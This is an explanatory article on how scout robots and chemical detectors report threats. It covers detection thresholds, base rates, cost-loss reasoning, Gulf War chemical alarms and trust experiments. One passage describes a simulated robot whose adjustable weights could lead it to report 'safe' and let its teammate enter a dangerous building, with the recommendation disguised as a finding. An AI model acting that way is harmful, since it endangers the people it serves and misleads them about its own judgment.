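# How robots should share threat information with the people they work alongside in hazardous missions

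## What a scout robot reports, and the two ways it can be wrong

A scout robot is a robot or unmanned sensor that examines a place before people enter it and reports what it finds. Armies and emergency services use scout robots to look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards, armed attackers and other dangers. Any sensor can be wrong, so the people waiting outside usually risk something whichever way they act on its report.

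*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) simulates this decision. A robot and a human teammate search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a chemical-weapon sensor, a camera and a microphone, and then reports that it is safe or dangerous. Suppose the robot reports that the doctor's office is safe. The teammate can walk straight in or first put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If there is a gunman or a toxic chemical inside, an unprotected teammate dies and the team has to restart its search of the whole town.

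A robot's report on a building has four possible outcomes. A hit is a report of a threat that is there, and a false alarm is a report of one that isn't. A miss is a failure to report a threat that is there, and a correct silence is raising no alarm at a safe building. A report of "safe" counts as silence. Of the two errors, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In the simulated town, a false alarm wastes a minute, while a miss can get someone killed and make the mission fail.

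### Sensitivity and the alarm threshold

Background vapours or electrical noise can raise a chemical detector's reading even in a safe building. Someone, usually the designer, has to set the alarm threshold, which is the reading at which the detector reports a threat. Lowering the threshold results in fewer missed threats but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*), separates the choice of threshold from how good the detector is. A plot of readings from many safe buildings and many dangerous ones would show two overlapping bell curves, one for each group. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the designer puts the threshold.

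Two figures are enough to calculate it: the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous buildings that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe buildings that do. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.56. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which real sensors only approximate.

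With d′ fixed at 2.56, the designer can have a 99% hit rate, but the false alarm rate then rises to 41%. The designer can instead lower the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the robot then catches only half of the threats. Reducing both errors requires a better sensor or more evidence, such as a second scan.

Designers mostly prefer the low threshold. According to Wickens and Colcombe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, this is usually because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. That is often true, but it doesn't account for the number of false alarms, which depends heavily on something outside the detector.

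### The base rate

The base rate is the share of places that hold a threat. If 10 of 1,000 buildings are dangerous, the base rate is 1%. The detector with the 90% hit rate and the 10% false alarm rate would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous buildings, but it would also give an alarm at 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms would be right, so the predictive value of an alarm (the probability that a threat is present given that the alarm has sounded) is about 8%. Silence is much more reliable, because only one of the 892 buildings where the detector stays silent would be dangerous, an error rate of about 0.1%.

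If 200 of the 1,000 buildings are dangerous instead, the same detector gives 180 hits and 80 false alarms, so an alarm is right 69% of the time. The detector is silent at the other 740 buildings, 20 of which are dangerous, so silence is wrong 2.7% of the time. The table adds the two other thresholds, with d′ still at 2.56.

| Dangerous buildings in 1,000 | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Alarm is right | Silence is wrong |
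|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 41% | 9.9 | 402 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 49% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 99% | 41% | 198 | 325 | 38% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 4 | 96% | 11% |

Even at the strictest threshold, an alarm in the quiet town is no more likely to be right than wrong. This is common for warning systems. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms may be false in some of the systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions.

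Using odds makes the arithmetic easier to do at a doorway. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 90/10, or 9. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, the same 8% chance as before. A second alarm from another sensor with the same error rates raises the odds to 81 to 99, or 45%, but only if the sensors err independently. A vapour that wrongly triggers one chemical detector will probably trigger another of the same model.

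Two common measures of a detector, overall accuracy and the "false alarm rate", are misleading here. In the quiet town the detector classifies 90% of buildings correctly, but a device that never gave an alarm would classify 99% correctly. The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous. In signal detection it means the share of safe places that set off the alarm (10% here), but some writers on weather warnings use it for the share of alarms that are false (92% here). A soldier who hears "10% false alarms" and takes it in the second sense will think 90% of alarms are correct.

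### When the gear is worth wearing

So an alarm may mean an 8% chance of danger. Whether that justifies wearing the gear depends on the burden of wearing it, c, which the person bears whether or not there is a threat, and the loss from meeting a threat without it, L. Let p be the probability of danger.

- With the gear on, the cost is c.
- With the gear off, the cost is L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of pL.

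Wearing the gear is cheaper on average when c is less than pL, that is, when p is greater than c/L.

Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's fable about the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop answering his false cries. They priced the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the wolf's damage at $600 (three sheep). The ratio of cost to damage is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his cries might then be false and still be worth answering, so on these figures the villagers gave up on him too early.

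In the simulated town, c and L are both measured in minutes. The gear takes one minute, and if starting again would take 20 (a figure chosen for illustration), c/L is 5%. In the quiet town the teammate should then wear the gear after an alarm, when the chance of danger is 8%, and leave it off after silence, when the chance is 0.1%. If the gear were slow and exhausting and c/L were 10%, it would not be worth wearing even after an alarm. If c/L were 0.05%, because L was a real death, the gear would be worth wearing even after silence. In both of these cases the detector makes no difference to what a sensible person does. With one building in 100 dangerous, this detector is useful only to people whose c/L lies between about 0.1% and 8%.

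The rule assumes that the gear protects fully. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) makes the same assumption by counting only the cost of the precaution, and none of the loss, for a hit. If gear prevents only a share e of the loss, the cut-off rises to c/(eL), so gear that halves the harm is worth its cost only at twice the probability of danger. This result looks odd because the rule allows only two choices and leaves out a third, staying out, which is open to a person with poor gear and a serious alarm.

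It also minimises the average loss, and a commander may care more about the worst day. In Stephenson's example of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the average monthly loss was lowest with a false alarm rate of 8%. The total monthly loss that only one month in 100 would exceed was lowest with a false alarm rate of 23%. People who most want to avoid a catastrophe therefore have a reason to accept more false alarms than the average would justify. Stephenson's calculation treats each day as independent, but several buildings in a town under chemical attack are likely to hold the agent at once. Such dependence generally makes total losses more variable, as he notes, which strengthens the case for the lower threshold.

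### What "safe" leaves out

The robot in the simulated town applies a version of the same rule. Its software estimates the probability of a threat from the sensor readings. It then predicts how each possible report would affect the teammate's health and the search time, weights those effects, and gives the report with the best expected result. Wang and colleagues point out that the weights are adjustable. If the weight on the teammate's health is low enough, the robot may let the teammate walk into a potentially dangerous building to finish the search sooner.

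Suppose the software estimates a 33% chance of danger in the doctor's office, and its weights amount to a c/L of 40%, so it reports "safe". The teammate's own c/L is 5%, so the teammate should wear the gear. The sensors have worked properly, and the estimate may be exactly right. But "safe" is a recommendation based on a c/L that is not the teammate's, even though it sounds like a statement of what is in the building. The teammate also cannot recover the estimate from the report, because this robot would report "safe" at both 1% and 39%.

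Adding the number would fix this. In one of the sentences that Wang and colleagues wrote for their robot, the robot adds that it is 67% confident that the office is safe, from which an attentive listener can infer a one-in-three chance of danger. Roulston and Smith argue more generally that a weather forecaster who issues a plain yes or no is assuming a cost-loss ratio and a tolerance for false alarms for everyone who hears it, while a probability lets each listener decide. The same argument applies to a team in which a medic is running to a casualty and a surveyor has all afternoon, because they face the same building with very different values of c.

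A probability can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues could set their robot to overestimate the accuracy of its sensors, which would make its percentages too close to 0 or 100.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

So far the person at the door has done the sum correctly. Real people respond to a machine partly according to how it has treated them before, and researchers have separate words for the two halves of that response. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds. Reliance is taking no precaution when the alarm is silent. The distinction comes from Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, and Chen (2009), in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, carried it into a simulated tank crew whose gunner received automatic cues about targets. (Wang and colleagues use "compliance" more loosely, for following any recommendation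 of the robot's, including "safe".)

People do not fully separate compliance with alarms from reliance on silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a laboratory test in which frequent false alarms reduced both. If the two were separate, compliance would depend on how often alarms are right and reliance on how often silence is right, so a low threshold would make people slow to answer alarms but quite relaxed without them.

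If false alarms make people less likely to comply, the best threshold is no longer c/L. Roulston and Smith modeled a simple case where the share of people who respond to a warning equals the probability at which it is issued, so only a tenth of the audience responds to warnings issued at 10%. If precautions cost very little compared with the loss, and every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, whereas the standard rule would put it close to zero. This is an argument for fewer alarms, which conflicts with Stephenson's. It is hard to say how much weight it deserves. For rare dangers and an audience very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold saved less than 5% of the expected cost, and they acknowledged that the real effect of false alarms on compliance was poorly understood. A team of four with a robot can also discuss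 its alarms, which the public cannot do with a weather service.

Complying with a false alarm wastes time, and relying on a silent detector that has missed a gunman can be fatal. People therefore need calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, so that they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude that influences behaviour but does not determine it, since a person may trust a machine and still have no time to use it. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust. The paper gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Trust that falls short of the machine's abilities is distrust, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers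 that could have helped them.

People can overtrust a robot that they have seen fail. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes a mock building fire in which people followed an emergency guide robot even after it had proved unreliable.

A person's trust in a robot can also be right overall but wrong for particular parts of it. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how much a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a machine. One robot in the simulated town has a faulty camera and a good chemical sensor, so its teammate should believe its reports about gas but doubt its reports about gunmen. A single level of trust in the whole robot, even if reasonable on average, will be too low for gas and too high for gunmen.

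To make that distinction, the teammate has to see something of how the robot reached its report. Transparency is how far people can see what the machine sensed, inferred and intends. Wang and colleagues divide it into separate disclosures, each with its own sentence template: what the robot's sensors picked up, how confident it is, how likely the teammate is to come to harm without protective gear, and how often one of its sensors fails. These are easy to confuse. For example, if one building in five holds armed gunmen, and the camera misses them 30% of the time and gives false alarms at 10% of the other buildings, then the chance of a gunman being inside when the camera reports none is about 8%, not 30%.

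### Four ways to divide the decision

How much a robot should disclose depends on how much of the decision it has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A scout robot can hand over to the person after any of the first three, or do all four itself.

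When the robot passes on only its raw readings, such as a detector value, a photograph or a recording, the person has to account for how often each sensor errs, how common threats are, and the drawbacks of wearing protective gear. A specialist at a desk may do this well, but someone under fire in a doorway probably will not. One advantage of raw readings is that they can expose a faulty sensor. If the robot reports that its camera detected nobody and a teammate then meets a gunman, the teammate knows to doubt the camera next time.

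**The robot gives a finding with its uncertainty.** It might report a 78% chance that the café is dangerous. The software has already combined the readings with a base rate, so the person only has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. The weak point is the base rate, which may not fit the town. A robot set up for a town where one building in five is dangerous will report a 69% chance of danger after a single alarm, but if the true figure is one in 100, the right answer is 8%. A teammate who knows that the town is quiet should lower the number only if the software has not already done so, and the teammate can't tell that from the number alone. The robot should therefore report the base rate it assumed along with the finding.

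The robot also needs a way to phrase how likely a threat is. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people made better medical trade-offs with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", yet said they preferred words to numbers. A graded alarm conveys likelihood more crudely. The cockpit display that Wickens and Colcombe tested had a middle level for "maybe", but it brought the pilots no overall benefit.

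**The robot recommends an action.** "Put on your gear" is quick to say and follow. But the recommendation also depends on a judgment in the robot's software about how bad each kind of error would be, so anyone checking the advice needs to know whose judgment that is. The simulated robot's bare "safe" counts as a recommendation too, although it is worded as a finding.

**The robot acts on its own.** A detector might close a vehicle's air vents as soon as it gives an alarm. The crew can reopen them, but a false alarm will have taken effect before anyone could judge it. That may be acceptable for vents, because closing them for a minute does little harm and breathing nerve agent does a great deal, so c/L is tiny. If a robot barred a rescue team from a building with casualties inside, c would be far larger, and an alarm with an 8% chance of being right would be a poor reason to do it.

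## Chemical alarms in the 1991 Gulf War

When the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in January 1991, American commanders thought that Iraq might use chemical weapons. Their troops relied heavily on two automatic detectors. The M8A1 was an unattended alarm that a unit placed upwind of its position. The Fox was a crewed armoured vehicle that drove ahead of other troops to look for contaminated ground. The US Army has since moved some of this work to unmanned machines. The Fox's crew and the troops behind it had to act on an automatic sensor's report, much as they would with a scout robot.

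Both detectors gave many alarms. According to the Army Inspector General's *Inquiry into Demolition of Iraq Ammunition* (1997), the war's only known chemical casualty was a soldier whose arm blistered after he explored an Iraqi bunker. People disputed for years whether any of the other alarms were right.

### The Fox's two-step report

Germany gave the United States 60 Fox vehicles before the fighting began. Each carried a mass spectrometer called the MM-1, which breaks the molecules in a sample into charged fragments (ions) and sorts them by weight. Every chemical produces its own pattern of fragments, which can be used to identify it. The Department of Defense explains in a July 1997 paper that the vehicle's main purpose was to find liquid agent on the ground. Two silicone wheels trailed behind it, and a crew member raised them in turn to a probe heated to 180°C, which vaporised whatever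 they had picked up.

Matching a complete pattern takes minutes, which is too long for unprotected troops driving towards nerve agent. The MM-1 therefore started with a faster check, which usually searched for only ten substances and compared only four ion peaks for each. The Department of Defense's *The Fox NBC Reconnaissance Vehicle* (2001), a revision of the earlier paper, lists nine chemical agents, including sarin, VX, mustard and lewisite, and "fats, oil, wax", a category for fuel, exhaust and oil smoke. If the four peaks matched and were strong enough, the MM-1 sounded an alarm.

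This first alarm meant only that something with similar peaks might be there. To identify it, the crew had to take a spectrum, a reading of all the ions in a cleaner sample. They stopped the vehicle, reversed if they had overrun the spot, and waited at least three minutes for the probe to cool to 120°C. Mixed vapours separate better at that temperature. They then lowered the probe to within a few centimetres of the ground, and the MM-1 searched its full library of 60 compounds for a match. This could take 5 to 10 minutes in all.

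The design makes sense in theory. In the quiet town of the previous section, a detector with a 99% hit rate gave about 10 true alarms and 402 false ones, so only 2.4% of its alarms were right. Suppose a second test confirms 95% of the true alarms and rules out 99% of the false ones (figures chosen for illustration). About 9 true alarms and 4 false ones remain, so roughly 70% of the confirmed alarms are right, compared with 2.4% of the alarms for people who never get the second test.

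Even when a good spectrum identified an agent, the Department of Defense held that the crew could be "confident, though not assured" that the agent was present. Proof to international standards still required a certified laboratory. If the display read "unknown", the crew could dismiss the agent named in the alarm but could not call the ground safe, because the substance might be a hazard missing from the library.

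### Settings that favoured false alarms over misses

The MM-1 stored three settings for each chemical that affected how readily it gave its first alarm. One of them, the interference parameter, set how much of another substance it took to suppress the alarm, on a logarithmic scale. At 1.0, it took ten times as much of the other substance as of the chemical, and at 2.0, the value for phosgene, it took a hundred times as much. The value for sarin, mustard, lewisite and cyclosarin was 8.0, so it took a hundred million times as much.

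The Senate's *Special Investigation Unit Staff Summary on the Fox Vehicle* describes the parameter as set "very low", which contradicts the published values. The unit may have been thinking of the parameter as a filter, and the filtering was weak. The unit agreed with the Pentagon that the setting was meant to avoid missing an agent such as sarin and that it caused more false alarms.

The reliability parameter set how far the four peaks could differ from the stored pattern and still count as a match. A higher value meant fewer misses but more false alarms, so the parameter worked as an alarm threshold. Technicians fixed it before the war based on the agents they expected to encounter.

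Adjusting either of these settings reduces one type of error but increases the other. The "impossible ion" instead adds evidence. It is a fragment that a similar chemical produces but the agent never does. For example, phosgene produces no ion at a weight of 109, so the MM-1 gave no phosgene alarm if it detected one there. This check removes false alarms without requiring a closer match, but the MM-1 would presumably miss phosgene in a cloud that also contained the similar chemical. Cyclosarin also had an impossible ion, but the department's examples show none for sarin, mustard or lewisite.

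Sarin was easy to confuse with CS, a riot-control agent. Sarin has a peak at a weight of 125 with a relative intensity of 25%, and CS has one at 126 with 18.7%. The first step could match CS to sarin, and the settings favoured the more dangerous chemical when two were that close. In September 1991, months after the war, a can of white powder broke at Camp Monterey in Kuwait, and two soldiers fell ill with watering eyes and nausea. One Fox gave an alarm for sarin, and a second gave alarms for both sarin and CS. A contractor who maintained the spectrometers then took full spectra with both vehicles and identified the powder as CS, and three outside experts agreed. The second sarin alarm had added very little evidence to the first, because both vehicles made the same four-peak comparison.

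The Fox could also set off its own alarm. Tests after the war showed that silicone in the sampling wheels and their lubricant gave off vapour at the hot probe, and that the vapour's ions resembled those of lewisite. Running a spectrum would have returned "unknown". Nobody had traced the fault during the war, so a crew that skipped the spectrum had no reason to suspect the wheels.

### Why crews skipped the second step

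In a short account of the war's detectors, the television producer Palfreman notes that Fox vehicles had to stop to take a spectrum, but many were driving along with tank convoys. On 24 February, when US Marines broke through two minefields into Kuwait, their Foxes sampled the air on the move and could not stop in the cleared lanes or go back for samples. One report in the Department of Defense's *Desert Storm Employment, Observations, and Lessons Learned* describes "a great deal of doubt" afterwards about whether chemical agents had been present.

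The Senate unit was more critical. It argued that a trained operator could have stopped and taken a spectrum, because a Fox operator in the first lane had reported no artillery attack and the plan included three waiting areas before the minefields. But a waiting area in front of a minefield is little help when the alarm sounds inside the minefield, and a column halted in a single cleared lane is in danger even without artillery fire.

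The unit's complaint about training is harder to answer. Crews took an intensive two-to-four-week course with no certifying test, and the Army did not publish a tactics manual for the Fox until August 1994. Operators also learned to take a spectrum only when an alarm reached an intensity of 4. Notes to the Department of Defense's 1997 paper give the alarm level as 0.9, apparently on the same scale. An alarm between those two levels alerted the crew, but their training did not call for the spectrum that would have explained it.

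The spectrum test could also come too late. The DVIDS military news report *Suspected Chemical Incidents 'Unlikely,' Reports Conclude* describes a Fox alarm for a blister agent that lasted several minutes on 25 February near Al Jabar air base in Kuwait. According to the Senate Special Investigation Unit, the alarm ended when the operator changed methods to begin a spectrum. Two crew members sitting on the roof without masks had no symptoms, and tests with a chemical kit were negative, so oil smoke is the likelier cause. But the wind was blowing at 10 to 15 miles an hour, and even at the lower speed, air travels about 800 metres in the three minutes that the probe needs to cool. The procedure suits a puddle, which will still be there when the probe is ready, but a cloud may have passed by then, so a negative spectrum would be weak evidence that the alarm was false.

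An ordinary spectrum also covered only the strongest substance in the sample. When Fox operators tested the clothing of the soldier with the blistered arm, they got alarms for HQ, a form of mustard, but could not get a spectrum of it because the clothing always gave a stronger reading for fat, oil and wax. Under the department's rules, a reading of "fats, oils, wax" marks a false alarm. Later analysis of the tapes did find HD, the common form of mustard. The Army had not taught its operators the series spectrum, a longer procedure that tests the weaker substances one by one.

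### The Fox and vapour

Fox vehicles on the move mostly sampled the air, which was the task they did worst. Their MM-1 detector drew in about one millilitre of air a minute, compared with about 1,000 for the M43A1, a detector built for nerve-agent vapour. The MM-1 needed 62 milligrams of sarin per cubic metre of air to sound an alarm, while the M43A1 needed 0.1 to 0.2.

The Department of Defense calculated how a concentration of 62 milligrams would affect someone without a mask. The dose is the concentration multiplied by the time in minutes. Symptoms begin at a dose of 1, which a person would reach in one second (62 × 1/60 = 1.03). A dose of 35 kills half of those exposed, and a person would reach it in 34 seconds. The MM-1 could take up to 45 seconds to respond, so its alarm might sound after many people had already taken in a fatal dose.

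A detector can therefore give frequent false alarms and still miss nearly all real threats. The settings made the MM-1 quick to match a pattern, but they could not help it detect vapour in air it never drew in. Its sensitivity (d′) to vapour was poor, and changing the threshold would not have improved it.

The Army knew that the Fox was weak at detecting vapour and added an M43A1 sensor to each vehicle. But the vehicle's exhaust set off the sensor, and the Senate unit learned on a visit to the Army's chemical-defence centre that crews had kept such sensors off most of the time. Many military personnel overestimated how well the Fox could detect vapour. A Marine Corps research paper praised it for "rapidly confirming that agents were not present". The lack of an alarm from a Fox sampling the air could not confirm this, and the Senate unit concluded that the vehicle had given troops "a false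 sense of security".

### The M8A1 alarm

The M8A1 was an M43A1 detector wired to as many as five alarm units, each with a horn and a flashing light. American forces took more than 12,000 of them to the Gulf, according to the Department of Defense's *M8A1 Automatic Chemical Agent Alarm* (1997). The M8A1 detected the vapour of nerve agents such as sarin and VX, but not blister agents such as mustard and lewisite or blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide. Iraq had mustard in its arsenal, so soldiers who relied on the alarm alone would have had no warning of a mustard attack.

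The M8A1 responded to many ordinary substances as well as nerve agent, because it measured the current from heavy ions and those substances produce similar ions. GulfLINK's *New DOD report explains M8A1 chemical alarms used in Gulf War* (1997) lists after-shave, perfume, floor wax, cigarette smoke, insecticides, paint fumes, engine exhaust and green smoke grenades. Blowing sand and oil smoke also set off the alarm.

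A low battery could also trigger the alarm. Batteries that normally lasted about 72 hours ran down in 30 to 32 in the desert. The Department of Defense quotes a request from the field for a separate low-battery signal, so that units would know at once what the alarm meant. This would have prevented these false alarms without changing the threshold.

The official procedure allowed for all this by treating the alarm as a cue to put on protective gear. Troops were to keep it on while someone tested the air with the M256A1, a chemical kit, which took 20 minutes or more. For vapour, the kit was a better second check than the Fox's spectrum because it could detect sarin at 0.005 milligrams per cubic metre, a twentieth of the M8A1's lower limit. Palfreman mentions pesticides, smoke and strong bleach among the causes of the kit's false positives, and the manuals required soldiers to repeat the test.

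Spending twenty minutes in a suit after one alarm is a minor burden compared with breathing nerve agent. But the M8A1s sounded so often that some soldiers lost confidence in them and others turned them off. An alarm that was turned off would miss any attack, which is the error the low threshold was supposed to prevent.

### Eight alerts in the 24th Infantry Division

The MM-1 could print its alarms on a paper tape. One operator, whose Fox supported the 24th Infantry Division, kept his tapes because he believed they proved that chemical agents had been present. In 1993, after reading about a Marine who was said to be sick from his service in the Gulf, he sent copies to the Army's experts through an officer at Fort Hood, Texas. He removed the names first because he feared for his career. The Department of Defense's *Fox Alerts in the 24th Infantry Division, Final Report* (2000) reconstructs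 eight incidents from two sets of copies.

| Alert (1991) | Alarm for | What the crew did | Investigators' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Feb, 10:12 am | Phosgene oxime, tabun | Changed sampling method; the alarm did not return | Vapour from the silicone wheels |
| 1 Feb, 3:29 pm | Tabun | Changed method; the alarm did not return | Vapour from the silicone wheels |
| 14 Feb, 9:24 am | HT mustard | Had just restarted the MM-1 without checking it | Weak signal; no alarm for HD, which normally accompanies HT |
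| 14 Feb, 10:02 am | Phosgene oxime | Took a spectrum six minutes later, which showed calibration gas | Test chemicals left in the probe |
| 24 Feb, 2:34 am | HT mustard | Changed method several times; the alarm did not return | Weak signal; no alarm for HD |
| 26 Feb, 8:47 pm | VX | Took no spectrum for over three hours, by then many kilometres away | Dirty probe, perhaps fumes from explosives |
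| 27 Feb, 12:08 to 12:38 am | A tabun ingredient, lewisite, HT mustard | Took spectra, which read "unknown" | Dirty probe |
| 27 Feb, 9:33 am | HT mustard | Took a spectrum a minute later, which showed calibration gas | Test chemicals left in the probe |

All the agent alerts had intensities below 2. The manufacturer thought true alarms highly unlikely at that level, and the crew's training did not call for taking a spectrum at intensities below 4. Several of the alarms probably resulted from how the crew maintained the MM-1. They checked it with harmless test chemicals and then failed to clean the probe, and on 14 February they kept working after a self-test showed that parts of the instrument were not ready.

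Army experts who studied the tapes in 1993 could neither confirm an agent nor rule one out "with 100% certainty", but firmly believed that all the detections were false alarms. In 1998 they saw the second set of tapes, which included more spectra, and became more confident. The department then went further than its experts and declared that this Fox "definitely" had not detected chemical agents.

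Its other reasons came from outside the tapes. United Nations inspectors had found no phosgene oxime or lewisite in Iraq's arsenal. Iraq's only tabun weapons were two aircraft bombs, and its aircraft had flown no ground attacks since 25 January. The unit was not under attack when the alarms sounded, no other detector supported them, and no unprotected soldiers near the vehicle reported symptoms. Because the detector responded only to sarin vapour concentrations that would harm people almost instantly, a true sarin alarm was very unlikely while unmasked soldiers nearby stayed healthy. The detector could barely detect VX vapour at all.

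"Definitely" is still too strong, and the experts' "highly unlikely" fits the evidence better. The inspectors could not account for all of Iraq's VX, and the National Institute for Standards and Technology declined to analyse the tapes because only one of the six spectra had a full printout.

The crew did not report the alerts to higher command. The platoon leader and the battalion's operations officer never heard of any, so their troops spent no time in protective gear because of the false alarms. But if one of the alerts had been real, the platoon would have driven on without masks. Two years later, the operator still believed he had found chemical weapons. Drawing on several such cases, the Department of Defense's *Capabilities and Limitations* recommends reporting the results of chemical tests back to the field, to prevent speculation and anxiety and to help specialists improve.

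### Khamisiyah

An M8A1 alarm at Khamisiyah, a large ammunition depot in southern Iraq, is harder to dismiss. On 4 March 1991, after the ceasefire, American engineers blew up 37 bunkers there. About 40 minutes later, at least one M8A1 sounded where they had gathered to watch. They had orders to put on full protective clothing when an alarm sounded. One company did, but many other soldiers put on only their masks, which the Army Inspector General blamed on a "cry-wolf" syndrome after many earlier false alarms. Their response is a field example of the fall in compliance that Dixon and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

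The soldiers did carry out the second step, and two of them reported partly positive results from their M256A1 kits. A company commander disputed one of these results, and repeat tests were negative. Nobody showed symptoms. The battalion's leaders decided it was a false alarm and sent no report up the chain of command.

In October 1991 Iraqi guides told United Nations inspectors that the depot had held chemical weapons. The inspectors drilled into a rocket from a nearby pit and found sarin and cyclosarin. Iraq declared that Bunker 73, one of the 37, had held such rockets, and in 1996 inspectors found debris there that supported this. Before the demolition, the engineers had searched the bunkers for munitions with coloured bands, but Iraq usually did not mark its chemical munitions this way. A CIA warning about the depot had reached the regional headquarters on 23 February but never reached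 the engineers' commander.

The alarm may have been right. It sounded after an explosion that probably released nerve agent, and two kit tests may have given a first hint of it. But a false alarm seems more likely. Repeat tests were negative, the soldiers had no symptoms, and according to the Department of Defense's *Demolition Operations*, the wind carried the smoke away from them. Dust, which often set off these alarms, was everywhere after the blast. Still, the soldiers were judging the alarm by their experience of exhaust fumes and flat batteries. The warning would have given them a much higher base rate, and so a reason to take this alarm more seriously than the others.

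On 10 March the engineers destroyed more of the depot, along with about 500 of the rockets in the pit. Most later argument about exposure concerns the cloud from that pit. In 1993 the Pentagon and the CIA concluded that no troops had been exposed to chemical agents. After the Pentagon acknowledged the Khamisiyah demolition in 1996, its estimates of how many troops might have been exposed rose from 5,000 that September to 98,910 in July 1997 and 101,752 in 2000. The later figures came from computer models of how the cloud spread.

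The GAO, Congress's audit office, rejected these estimates in *Gulf War Illnesses* (2004). It found that the models were not fully developed for tracking agents over long distances and that their figures for the amount and purity of the agent were unreliable. The models also underestimated the height of the plumes from wartime bombing, and the field tests behind them did not reproduce the real explosions. Different models placed the cloud over different troops, so a soldier could count as exposed in one and unexposed in another. Health studies that compared the two groups may therefore have misclassified many people. GAO recommended that nobody use the models in further studies of veterans' health. The Department of Veterans Affairs agreed, but the Pentagon did not. GAO's criticism was of the plume estimates, so it does not make the Fox alerts any more likely to have been right.

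People near an M8A1 alarm could have been exposed to sarin even if it stayed silent. The Inspector General put the possible doses between 0.013 milligram-minutes per cubic metre, a limit for the general population, and 1, the dose at which symptoms begin. Ten minutes of exposure to sarin at 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre, half the lowest level the M8A1 could detect, would have given a dose of 0.5 without setting off the alarm. That dose is nearly 40 times the general-population limit.

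## Laboratory tests of false alarms against misses

Nobody could test whether earlier false alarms explained the soldiers' weak response at Khamisiyah, because there was no second battalion with a detector that gave fewer false alarms to compare. In a laboratory, psychologists can give one group an aid prone to false alarms and another group an aid prone to misses, and keep everything else the same.

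Most of these experiments test Meyer's proposal that false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and misses reduce reliance. If so, people whose aid often misses threats should respond to every alarm immediately but keep checking for threats when it is silent. Checking takes attention from other work, so the experimenters usually give participants a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops.

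### Simulated drone flights

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. The participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures, with an alert to help them. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use unreliable aids, describes versions of the alert that made ten correct detections and either five false alarms or five misses.

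Participants handled the failures worse when the alarm system gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent". But Dixon and colleagues later pointed out that the false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The measures were too insensitive to settle whether the two were independent.

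Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the gaze of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation. Over ten failures, one group's aid made three false alarms and one miss, and another's made three misses and one false alarm. When an alert sounded while pilots were inspecting a target, those with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges after 4 seconds, about as fast as pilots with a perfect aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, then spent about 7 more making sure the failure was real. They caught 42% of the failures that occurred during these inspections, while pilots with no aid caught 92%. These percentages are rough because each pilot met only ten failures.

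In quieter periods, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 5.7% for pilots with the perfect aid, which fits Meyer's proposal. The results for the false-alarm group fit it less well. Their aid caught nearly every failure, so they had little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent, yet they spent 11.3% of their time on them, almost as much as pilots who had no aid.

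### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley thought that earlier experiments had too few errors to show such an effect clearly, often only two or three of the main kind, so they gave their participants 32. Each of 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge on the same screen. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. For example, a student might have to work out that it showed 5,975 and then decide whether that was within 800 of 5,500.

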